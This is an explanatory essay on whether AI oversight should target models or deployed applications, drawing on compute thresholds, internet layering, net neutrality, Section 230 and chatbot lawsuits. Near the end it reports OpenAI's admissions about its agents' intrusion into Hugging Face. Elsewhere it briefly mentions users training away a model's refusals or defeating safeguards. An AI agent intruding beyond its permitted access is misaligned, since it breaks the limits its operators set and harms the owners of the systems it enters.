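# Should oversight of general-purpose AI attach to models or to deployed applications?

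## What does it mean to oversee a model rather than an application?

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are examples. A handful of companies train the most capable models, and far more businesses, public bodies and individuals use them, as chatbots, coding assistants or tools for sorting job applications. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere have to decide where along this chain legal duties should fall. Some want rules for the model itself, because they think certain dangers exist before anyone has built a product. Others want rules only for applications, meaning the products and services that use a model for particular people or purposes. A smaller group wants rules for the company.

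### From training run to product

The chain starts with the developer, the company that trains the model (EU law calls it the model's "provider"). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes how the developer collects text, images and other data from across the internet and feeds them to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes a mistake, the training software adjusts those strengths, which are recorded as numbers called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. The main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but has not yet been adjusted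 for particular behaviour or uses.

The developer then adjusts the base model by training it further on selected examples and rewarding answers that people prefer or, in areas such as mathematics and coding, that pass software checks. Much of what users think of as a model's manner, including its refusals, comes from this stage.

The developer then chooses whether and how to give others access to the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and offer hosted access, so that a customer's software sends requests over the internet and gets answers back. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) point out in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that this leaves the developer with considerable control, because it can set conditions, log what customers do and respond to misuse. The customer decides what the model is used for and can test it in that setting, but may have little power to examine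 or retrain it. The developer can instead publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download. A customer with enough computing power can then inspect and change every weight. The developer loses control over what happens downstream, and no one can recall the copies. A third option is internal deployment, in which only the developer uses the model.

A model generally has to be built into an application before people can use it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is an application that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access. The application may be built by the model's developer or by another firm. The deployer is the organisation that puts an AI system to use, such as a hospital or a bank. The EU's AI Act divides duties in much the same way, across what CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, calls a three-layer chain of model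 providers, system providers and deployers.

The line between a model and an application is somewhat unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found definitions of "AI model" sparse and often circular. They propose that a model consists of the trained weights plus the architecture needed to run them, and that an AI system adds an interface and whatever else connects the model to the world. Under these definitions, a firm that rewrites a model's standing instructions changes only the application, while a firm that trains extra weights and attaches them changes the model.

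Two of their cases show why the distinction matters to courts and regulators. AlienChat was a Chinese companion app that ran on another company's model. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. They had argued that the capacity for sexual content came with the model, but the court looked at what they had done with the model, including their changes to its instructions and safety settings. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, the service, partly over personal data that OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and user rights, but never publicly clarified whether it had removed the data from the model, so the order against the application may not have resolved the complaint about training data.

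### Four questions inside one rule

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), advises policymakers to decide which harm they want to address before they pick a point on the chain. Even then, "regulate the model" is ambiguous, because a rule must also specify what triggers it, who bears the duty, when it applies and what it requires. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses as its main examples two American bills that specified these things very differently, neither of which became law.

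| | California, SB 1047 (2024) | Texas, HB 1709 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of at least $100 million | An AI system that makes decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services or opportunities such as jobs |
| Duty-bearer | The developer | Developers, distributors and business users, small businesses excepted among the users |
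| Timing | Before harm, and again after it | With each covered use, whether or not harm follows |
| Demand | A safety plan and reasonable care, with damages for failure | A risk management plan and an impact assessment |

Approaches to regulating AI are named after what triggers their rules. In model-based regulation, the trigger is a property of the model, such as its capabilities or the computation used to train it. In use-based regulation, it is what somebody does with an AI system. In entity-based regulation, it is a feature of the company, and Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour this approach, suggest spending of more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

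The name leaves the other three answers open. HB 1709 had a use-based trigger and still put duties on developers. A law could also take one large model as its trigger and then regulate the whole company, including how it screens staff for saboteurs. The demands range from disclosure, through risk protocols and independent audits, to licences and the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and a legislature could attach any of them to any trigger. Much of the argument over "regulating models" is about licensing, which someone can reject while accepting a duty to disclose.

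The term "use-based" is also ambiguous. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, separates rules on use from rules on conduct. Rules on use govern what people may do with AI in places such as classrooms or insurance offices, while rules on conduct forbid acts such as fraud, whether or not AI is involved. Many people who say they want to regulate use would be content with rules on conduct, most of which already exist.

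When a duty can take effect depends partly on what triggers it, because a duty cannot bind a company that does not yet know the law covers it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, calls the point when a quantity becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but it can measure capabilities only once the model exists and effects on the public only after deployment. So the number of users would not be a sensible trigger for a rule about the choice of training data.

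This is a large part of the appeal of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. There are fairly settled methods for counting it, and the operators of computing facilities may be able to check the count. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 and presumes that models above it pose "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them base their thresholds on training, and none imposes duties based on the computation a model uses when people run it.

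That gap has become a bigger problem since September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Training compute is also getting harder to count, because it is unclear whether the total should include computation spent on generating artificial training data or on runs that failed and had to restart. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that training compute works best, if lawmakers use it at all, as an easy first filter for deciding whom to look at more closely.

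### One model, four routes

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a model called Larch with 2 × 10^26 operations, and that two simple rules are in force. The use-based rule requires anyone who supplies or runs AI for a listed purpose, such as medical care, hiring or lending, to test it for that purpose first. The model-based rule requires the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and to publish the results before release.

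A software firm buys hosted access to Larch, connects it to patient records and sells a hospital a triage tool that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The use-based rule fits this case well because it covers the firm and the hospital, which know which patients arrive and how a wrong ranking could harm them. It does not cover Larch's developer unless the legislature extends it to developers, as the Texas bill did. If the error comes from Larch itself, the hospital can complain about it but probably cannot fix it. The model-based rule does cover the developer, but a test for weapons knowledge would not show whether the tool underrates chest pain in women.

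The developer also offers Larch to the public as a chatbot, so it is now developer, application builder and deployer at once. A chatbot has no particular purpose, which makes the use-based rule hard to apply. One person wants a recipe, and the next describes a pain in the arm and asks whether to call an ambulance. It is unclear whether answering the second person counts as medical care. Ball raised the same puzzle about the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions. GPT-4o could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, so Ball asked whether ChatGPT had become unlawful in European schools. The model-based rule avoids the puzzle because it applies to the developer whatever users ask. However, it may miss the chatbot's filters and standing instructions if the law defines "model" as narrowly as Sun and colleagues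 do.

Next, the developer publishes Larch's weights. A hospital that downloads them for triage falls under the use-based rule just as before. The rule doesn't cover a criminal who downloads them, trains away the refusals and writes malware, because malware is not on the list of purposes. Criminal law does cover it, but the police first have to find someone who is running a private copy that no company monitors. The model-based rule can help only before publication, because afterward the developer can neither withdraw the weights nor see who has them. That rule might also apply to the criminal as the developer of a new model, depending on how the law treats alterations, but this seems unlikely to deter someone who is already committing a crime.

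Finally, suppose the developer never releases Larch and instead uses it to write the code for its successor. The use-based rule would not apply, because there is no customer and AI research is not a listed purpose. As drafted, the model-based rule would not apply either, because it requires tests only before release. A legislature could fix this by imposing the duty at training or at first internal use. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a variant in which the developer uses its model to trade on financial markets. A use-based rule on trading could cover that, but they note that the danger may also depend on the company's other models, its staff and its strategies. An entity-based rule would apply to the developer in either case, provided the company spent enough to qualify.

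### Two positions and a shared precedent

Advocates of regulating use argue that people are harmed when somebody uses a model, so the law should hold that person or company to account and leave those who build models free to develop them. Perault (2025) makes this case for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. By contrast, the AI Now Institute, a research group, told EU lawmakers in a 2023 brief that products built on general-purpose models inherit risks that "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer".

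Both camps compare AI to the internet because it also had a few shared technical foundations supporting an enormous variety of services, most of which nobody had foreseen when the law took shape. Perault observes that American law put no burdens on TCP/IP, HTTP or SMTP, the protocols that carry data, web pages and email, and punished people who used them to break the law. This approach reflects what legal scholars call the layers principle, the idea that law should regulate a problem at the layer of the network where it arises.

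Critics draw on a different part of the same history, intermediary liability, which is a service's legal responsibility for what its users do or publish through it. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) told a US Senate committee that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from much of that responsibility, had enabled unchecked harms, and asked whether Congress would repeat its mistakes with AI. The government also took an active role in the early internet. Blair Levin, who worked on telecommunications policy at the Federal Communications Commission in the 1990s, recalls in a16z's *Beyond Preemption* that "we regulated on behalf of it", by stopping local telephone companies from charging whatever they liked for dial-up connections, then the only way to get online.

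## Why did internet law mostly leave the network itself alone?

Perault's account of internet history, that the law left the protocols alone and punished the people who misused them, is about half right. American law rarely required the companies that run the network to police what travels over it, largely for a technical reason. Engineers designed the internet's core to operate with very little information about what it carries, so rules about content tend to work badly there. Legal scholars later turned that observation into a general principle. But governments did regulate the network for other purposes, including price, access and wiretapping.

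### Layers and the end-to-end argument

The internet divides the work of communication among layers, each relying on the one below it. *The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) lists six.

| | Layer | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Content | The words, images and sounds that people exchange |
| 2 | Application | Programs and their protocols, such as the web and email |
| 3 | Transport | Software that cuts data into packets and reassembles them (TCP) |
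| 4 | Internet protocol | Software that addresses packets and routes them between networks (IP) |
| 5 | Link | The interface between that software and the hardware |
| 6 | Physical | Copper wire, optical cable, satellite links |

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler uses only three layers: physical infrastructure, logical infrastructure (all the software) and content. Solum and Chung fit their six layers inside his three. Engineers usually count five because they leave out content.

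Yoo's 2013 law review article, *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy*, compares the internet's layers to office mail. An employee puts a memo in an internal envelope. The mail room puts that envelope, unopened, inside a postal one, and the post office loads it into a shipping container with a bar code. At the other end, people undo the wrapping in reverse order, and only the recipient reads the memo. Each layer of the internet likewise wraps whatever it gets from the layer above and reads only the outermost label. Users' computers run all the layers, while the routers that pass packets between networks run only the bottom three. A router therefore handles a packet the same way whether it carries part of a law review article or part of a pop song.

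*End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, a 1984 paper by the MIT computer scientists Saltzer, Reed and Clark, gave the classic reason for keeping the core this simple. A program that receives a file has to check the whole file for damage, because a bad disk might have corrupted it before it reached the network. If the network also checked the data at every step, most of that work would be wasted. More generally, a job belongs at the two ends if only the programs there have the information to do it completely. Doing part of it in the core makes sense only to improve performance.

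Functions in the network's core also burden applications that don't need them. Someone on a voice call can tolerate a missing packet, but waiting for a replacement can wreck the conversation. The internet's designers therefore let the computers at each end decide whether to resend lost data.

*Application-Centered Internet Analysis* (Wu, 1999) compares the internet to household electricity. A television and a power saw run on the same current, and the appliance makers decide what each one does. On the telephone network, by contrast, shared standards determined nearly everything that mattered about a telephone. Wu concluded that legal analysis should usually begin with the application. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the US Supreme Court had given the internet full free-speech protection, partly on the ground that online content does not arrive uninvited. Wu pointed out that this described web pages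 fairly well but not junk email.

### The layers principle

Solum and Chung drew on the engineering to advise legislators, regulators and judges to "respect the integrity of the layers", a principle with two corollaries.

Under the principle of layer separation, no rule should require one layer of the network to treat data differently based on information available only at another. Suppose a government told internet providers to refuse all packets from file-sharing programs. The network's lower layers normally cannot tell which program sent a packet. To enforce the rule, someone would have to set up a central registry of applications and stamp each packet with a registry number. New programs would then depend on the registry.

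Under the principle of minimising layer crossing, a government with a compelling reason to cross layers should still choose the feasible rule with the shortest distance between the layer it regulates directly and the layer it wants to affect. Solum and Chung define the distance between layers x and y as |O(x) − O(y)|, where O is the layer's number in the table. Blocking a single web page because of its content has a distance of 1, since web addresses belong to the application layer. Blocking the numerical address of the machine that hosts the page has a distance of 3, and cutting the cable has a distance of 5.

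Solum and Chung's starkest example is a government that tries to keep out pornography by severing the physical links between its country and the rest of the internet. The rule is overbroad because it also blocks baseball scores and scholarly papers. It is also underinclusive because people can still reach pornography over a satellite link, through an international phone call, or on servers inside the country. Their fit thesis is that rules that cross layers inherently have both faults, because the lower layers lack the information to separate the targeted traffic from everything else. The damage tends to grow with the number of layers between the rule and its target. Blocking one page affects only that page, whereas blocking a machine's address blocks everything on the machine.

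The transparency thesis is about innovation. Solum and Chung call a network transparent if its lower layers don't inspect the data they carry or treat it differently by type. On such a network, people can launch a new application without asking anyone's permission. Tim Berners-Lee did this with the web, which ran on the existing internet without requiring changes to it. If it had required changes, he would have had to persuade network managers to pay for them, and Solum and Chung think he would have failed, possibly even with his own employer, the physics laboratory CERN. Rules that make the network discriminate between kinds of traffic create similar obstacles for later inventors.

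The fit thesis seems to me better supported than the transparency thesis, because it follows from how the network works. The transparency thesis relies heavily on a counterfactual about one invention, and Solum and Chung acknowledge that open documentation and the prospect of profit also encouraged innovation. But the fit thesis depends on the lower layers being unable to read what they carry, which is only partly true. Yoo reports that major internet providers routinely sample traffic using deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of packets as well as their headers. A provider that can do this can block more precisely, at least when the contents are not encrypted.

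Solum and Chung propose a strong presumption against crossing layers, not an absolute ban. A regulator can overcome it by showing a compelling interest and considering alternatives that respect the layers. The regulator can't reject an alternative just because it costs more or works less well. A serious threat to national defence would count as a compelling interest, but merely offensive content would not. They accept that cutting an enemy's links in wartime might be justified.

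One reason not to simply weigh each proposed rule on its merits is that programmers can work around a single intrusion, so each new one seems minor, even though many of them together would make the network opaque. Another is that nobody can estimate the value of an application that nobody has thought of yet. Solum and Chung also doubt that judges and legislators, few of whom have ever written software, can predict how a rule would affect programmers.

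The principle can't have caused the law's restraint, much of which came before 2004. Solum and Chung found only a handful of American common-law decisions that recognised the internet's layers, but they did find similar reasoning in older law. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for people who copied television programmes on its video recorders, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses. Solum and Chung note that this reasoning would not protect a device with almost no lawful uses. Free-speech rulings such as *Reno* and Section 230's protection for online services also discouraged content rules.

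### What the engineering does not settle

Edward Felten, a computer scientist, read a draft of the article and replied in *Layers*, a 2003 Princeton CITP blog post. Solum and Chung had presented the end-to-end principle as a consequence of layering, but Felten objected that they had built it into their assumptions. A network with deep layering everywhere, including in the core, would violate the end-to-end principle. The internet has most of its layering at the ends because its designers had already decided to keep the core simple. In the published version, Solum and Chung conceded that some layered networks would not be transparent, and that anyone redesigning the internet from scratch would need both principles.

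Felten also gave an example in which both principles lead to the wrong answer. Network address translation lets many devices, such as those in one home, share a single public internet address. It violates layering and the end-to-end principle, yet it is widespread and useful. A law banning it would comply with both principles but would conflict with the internet as people use it. Felten thought that regulation inconsistent with either principle was usually unwise, but that rules of thumb were a poor substitute for knowing how the network works.

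In *A Deference to Protocol*, Whitt (2013) tries to make the principle less narrow. Whitt, a policy executive at a Google subsidiary, asks lawmakers to respect the internet's "functional integrity", which includes features such as the interconnection of separate networks. The broader principle covers more of what makes the internet useful, but it is vaguer and lacks the simple measure of distance that made the original easy to apply.

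Yoo's objection is more basic. Any set of layers reflects a judgement about which parts of a system need information from each other, and that judgement can go out of date. Wireless networks are his best example. When a computer gets no acknowledgement that a packet has arrived, it treats this as a sign of congestion and slows down. This works well on wires, which rarely lose packets for any other reason. Wireless networks also lose packets to interference and dead spots, so the computer may slow down when it only needs to resend. Some operators therefore run software in the base station that reads transport-layer information and quickly resends missing packets. Firewalls and spam filters also read information that strict layering would hide from them.

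Engineers disagree about whether these shortcuts are worth the added complexity. Yoo argues that the law should not settle the question by writing today's layers into a statute. Layering makes innovation easier when a new idea fits the existing design but harder when it does not.

I think this weakens Solum and Chung's argument less than it might seem to. Their principle, as they apply it, restrains governments, so an operator that reads packets at its own base station does not breach it. They oppose statutes that mandate layering because they think legislators and judges would implement it badly. They also say that engineers may one day develop a better architecture. Yoo's warning applies more strongly to people who wanted regulators to judge network operators' conduct by layering. Some of them proposed that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, first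 ask whether an operator's traffic management was consistent with the layers.

### The rules that did apply to the network

The oldest of these is common carriage, which requires businesses that carry goods or messages for the public to serve everyone on fair terms. The Communications Act of 1934 imposed it on telephone companies, whose lines later gave most households their first connection to the internet. From 1980 the FCC kept these duties on basic transmission but mostly left alone the data services that ran over it. The limits on dial-up charges that Levin recalls belong to the same tradition. Solum and Chung quote the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Lawrence Lessig, who saw common carriage as a version of the end-to-end principle because a carrier must accept whatever paying customers bring. Regulation therefore produced part of the openness that people credit to an unregulated network.

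Wiretapping law went further into the network's design. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) requires telephone carriers to build their systems so that police with legal authority can intercept a customer's calls. In 2005 the FCC extended it to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. This is a heavy burden on infrastructure, but it does not require carriers to police content. A carrier can comply by copying one customer's traffic, without sorting everybody's messages by what they say.

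Net neutrality, the closest modern relative of common carriage, requires internet providers to carry traffic without blocking, slowing or favouring particular content or applications. It fits the transparency thesis well, since a provider can obstruct a new application just as a government can. Solum and Chung worried that cable companies might block streaming video to protect their television business, and accepted that regulators might sometimes act against private threats to the layers.

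The case against net neutrality is that treating some traffic differently can be useful. Yoo cites Plusnet, a British provider that used deep packet inspection to prioritize traffic and won awards for its service quality. He also points out that market power can arise at any layer, as the antitrust cases against Microsoft and Google suggest, so a rule that covers only the network may miss it. But neither point shows that a provider with few local competitors will use its control over traffic to benefit its customers.

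American policy on net neutrality has gone back and forth. In 2008 the FCC ruled against Comcast, a cable company, for interrupting connections made by the file-sharing program BitTorrent. Comcast said it was managing congestion. It later switched to slowing its heaviest users when part of the network was congested, whatever application they were using. An appeals court overturned the FCC's ruling in 2010, and a 2014 decision struck down most of the rules the agency had adopted in the meantime. The FCC then classified broadband as a common-carrier service in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and reversed itself again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court held that broadband is an "information service" under the statute, so the FCC cannot impose common-carrier duties on it. This leaves the United States without a federal net neutrality rule, although some states, including California,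 have their own.

Since 2016, the European Union's Open Internet Regulation has required internet providers to treat all traffic equally, while allowing reasonable traffic management and specialised services that need guaranteed quality. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against packages that let customers keep using selected apps at full speed after their data ran out, while the provider blocked or slowed everything else. The regulation still allows providers to block particular content when EU or national law requires it, including under orders to block specific sites.

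## What did shielding intermediaries from liability achieve, and does the shield fit AI developers?

People who publish libel, share pirated music or commit fraud online are often anonymous or have no money, so victims sue the companies that transmit or store the material. From the late 1990s, the United States and the European Union limited such suits. They gave the most protection to companies that only transmit other people's material, and usually less to companies that store it. Lawmakers were not thinking of companies whose software composes the material itself, and courts are only now deciding how to treat them.

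### Three shields

In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable for a user's libel as if it were a newspaper, partly because it moderated its message boards, so a service that removed nothing would have been safer. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which provides that no online service shall be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, gives the standard example of a libel posted on Facebook, for which the person who posted it is responsible and Meta is not. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has not protected them from some claims over sex trafficking.

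A federal appeals court read the protection broadly in *Zeran v. AOL* (1997). An anonymous AOL user had advertised T-shirts with jokes about the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, got abusive calls, at one point about every two minutes. He argued that AOL, like a bookshop, should be liable once it knew about the posts. The court disagreed, partly because such liability would encourage services to delete whatever anyone complained about. Under *Zeran*, a host keeps its protection even if it knows about a libel and leaves it up.

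Copyright has its own rules in section 512 of the US copyright act, which Congress added in 1998. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* describes its four safe harbours, which cover carrying traffic, caching (keeping temporary copies to speed up access), hosting and linking. Companies that cache, host or link must remove infringing material after a proper notice. Internet access providers have no such duty because the file has already passed through their networks by the time a notice arrives. To qualify for any of the safe harbours, a company must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, but it need not monitor its users.

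The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 divided services into conduits, caches and hosts, and applied these categories to illegal content of every kind. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps them.

| What the company does | Section 230 (libel and most other US civil claims) | Section 512 (US copyright) | EU rules (all illegal content) |
|---|---|---|---|
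| Carries traffic | Protection, even after notice | Protection without takedown duties | Protection if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the contents |
| Caches | The same | Takedown after notice | Removal once it knows that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered removal |
| Hosts | The same | Takedown after notice or on learning of infringement | Protection until it knows of illegal content, and afterwards if it acts quickly |

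Section 230 is unusual in protecting hosts as fully as conduits. The other two regimes follow something like the layers principle and impose the fewest duties on companies that know little about the content passing through them.

The DSA also imposes duties that apply whether or not a company is liable for a particular post. All intermediaries must publish their content rules and a point of contact. Hosts must let people report illegal content and give reasons when they remove something. Online platforms, which spread users' material to the public, must also handle appeals, although small firms are exempt from many of the platform duties. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess and reduce the risks their services pose to society, and pay for independent audits. The European Commission can fine them up to 6%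 of worldwide turnover.

### Benefits and costs

The common claim that Section 230 created the modern internet is difficult to test because the law took effect across the whole country at once, leaving no American companies without it for comparison. American internet firms also had plenty of venture capital and a large domestic market, which could also explain their success.

Better evidence on investment comes from a related copyright dispute. In 2008 an appeals court ruled that when customers recorded television programmes on a cable company's servers, the customers, not the company, made the copies. The economist Josh Lerner (2011) compared venture capital investment in cloud computing in the United States and Europe before and after the ruling, and estimated that it led to between $728 million and $1.3 billion of extra American investment over two and a half years. This suggests that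 investors care about who is liable for users' acts. But the estimate doesn't measure Section 230's effect on investment, and other differences between the two markets may explain part of the estimated increase.

For new companies, much of the benefit of Section 230 may lie in getting weak suits dismissed before they become expensive. The law has never guaranteed this. David Ardia (2010) examined 184 court decisions on it and found that more than a third of the claims survived the defence. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect a company from being sued. Mike Masnick, a longtime defender of the law, objects on Techdirt's *section 230* page that early dismissal was its main value.

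The evidence on speech is stronger and supports the *Zeran* court's worry about notices. In 2004 Sjoera Nas of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, posted a text from 1871 through ten internet providers, then demanded its removal while posing as the representative of a fictitious copyright owner. The copyright had expired long before, but seven of the ten took the text down. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) hand-coded 1,826 requests from a pool of more than 108 million, mostly addressed to Google's web search. About 4% targeted material that didn't match the copyrighted work, and another 28% or so raised clear doubts about their validity. Some of the doubtful requests may have been valid, but even a 4% error rate would mean millions of mistaken requests across the whole pool.

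The shield hurts people like Zeran, who got no compensation from AOL. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on Grindr, a dating app, and sent about 1,100 men to his home and workplace, by Herrick's count. Herrick complained repeatedly to Grindr and then sued. In 2019 an appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, largely because of Section 230. No one knows how many people are in this position, because those whose lawyers expect to lose usually don't sue.

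But removing the protection can change what companies are willing to host without compensating victims. After Congress passed the sex-trafficking exception in 2018, Craigslist closed its personal ads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used the new criminal provision only once and that no court had awarded civil damages under the law. Sites had also moved abroad, which made evidence harder to collect.

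### Knowledge is not enough

Even without a shield, a plaintiff must show that the intermediary did something wrong. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts to some users. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding requires conscious and culpable participation, and that running a service on the same terms for everyone, including terrorists, is not enough. The companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, concerned whether Section 230 covers recommendations. Gilchrist complains in *The Changing Landscape of AI Regulation in the United States* that the court disposed of the case in three pages and left that question open.

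*Cox v. Sony* applied similar reasoning to an access provider. Ochoa recounts that record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. Over two years Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. As a result, it lost the section 512 safe harbour, and a jury awarded $1 billion. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 for Cox. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but warned that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, because access providers now face little liability even without it.

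Ochoa thinks the majority overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony had no further contact with its video recorders after selling them, whereas Cox had a continuing relationship with its subscribers and could identify them and cut them off. An AI developer that offers hosted access can similarly close a customer's account, while one that has published its weights is more like Sony. Under the majority's rule, this difference hardly matters in copyright, because knowledge alone does not create liability in either case. The law firm Knobbe Martens thinks the decision may affect generative AI services. It should help a developer most when a user infringes, and much less when the complaint is about what the developer itself copied or generated.

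### Is a model's output "provided by another"?

Section 230 protects a company from liability only for information that someone else provided. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) explains that, in the Ninth Circuit, a website loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A website would not lose protection for adding a border to a libellous post, but it would if it added the libel itself.

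The argument for protecting AI developers is that their models resemble search engines or summarising tools. Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters* predicts that companies like OpenAI will make this comparison. People wrote the training data, and a user supplies the prompt. The developer can't predict each answer, much as a search company can't predict each page of results. Sometimes the user contributes most to the output, for example by defeating the safeguards to obtain a forged letter. Eric Goldman, a law professor whom Brown quotes, has suggested that courts may treat the model and the user as co-creators, a status with no clear precedent.

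The opposing argument starts from the fact that a chatbot usually produces new sentences. An article in the *Daily Journal*, a legal newspaper, argues that a model isn't "remixing" other people's information if the false statement didn't exist before the chatbot produced it. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, told the *Washington Post* in 2023 that the law would be no defence when ChatGPT creates illegal content. Treating the chatbot as a separate speaker would also be odd because, as the law professor Eugene Volokh points out, the victim of a libel would then have no one to sue.

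The second argument seems stronger for most, but not all, of what chatbots write. A chatbot that quotes a web page word for word is acting much like a search engine, but one that invents a criminal record for a real person is not. A company that uses other people's data can still be the content provider. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a court held LiveRamp, a data broker, to be the content provider of dossiers it had compiled on individuals.

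Two rulings by federal judge Richard Seeborg on 24 March 2026 show where Section 230's protection may end. Both involved Facebook advertisements that lured people into fraudulent Chinese penny-stock schemes. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI had produced some of the false text and images, and Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Goldman (2026) thinks *Bouck* could mean that Section 230 protects a model's output only where the output repeats existing material.

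The *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to write the false statements, but they still lost. In June Seeborg held that if Meta had done so, the case was really about securities fraud, which a federal statute keeps out of this kind of state-law suit.

Section 230 could also shift liability from AI applications towards the models they use. Suppose a software firm passes on a libel that another company's model composed. The firm could argue, with some plausibility, that someone else provided the information, and courts might accept this. The model's developer could not make the same argument. The firm's case would be weaker if its own instructions or additional training had contributed to the libel.

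### The suits against chatbot makers

Most plaintiffs have tried to avoid the question by suing over a chatbot's design. The leading case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought by a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the suit and that product liability does not apply to a service or to ideas, according to a filing quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but let the wrongful death claim and several others proceed.

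The judge treated the chatbot as a product and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that its output was protected speech. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* notes that the ruling did not address Section 230. According to the mother's lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project, Google also remained a defendant because she had alleged that it gave Character.AI significant help while knowing of the dangers. Liability may therefore reach companies further up the supply chain. The parties settled in early 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or caused the death.

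OpenAI faces many more suits. California courts have grouped some of them as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), including one by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports 13 new complaints from two days in October, eight of them by state attorneys general who accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The states also cite OpenAI's admissions about its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa's suit has a separate count over how the company tests autonomous agents, so it is partly about a developer's own conduct before any customer is involved.

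OpenAI's defences vary with the claim. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that OpenAI won a libel case in Georgia in 2025, where the court found that ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact. In the California cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" instead of a product. According to the National Law Review, that argument would decide the matter if the court agreed. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

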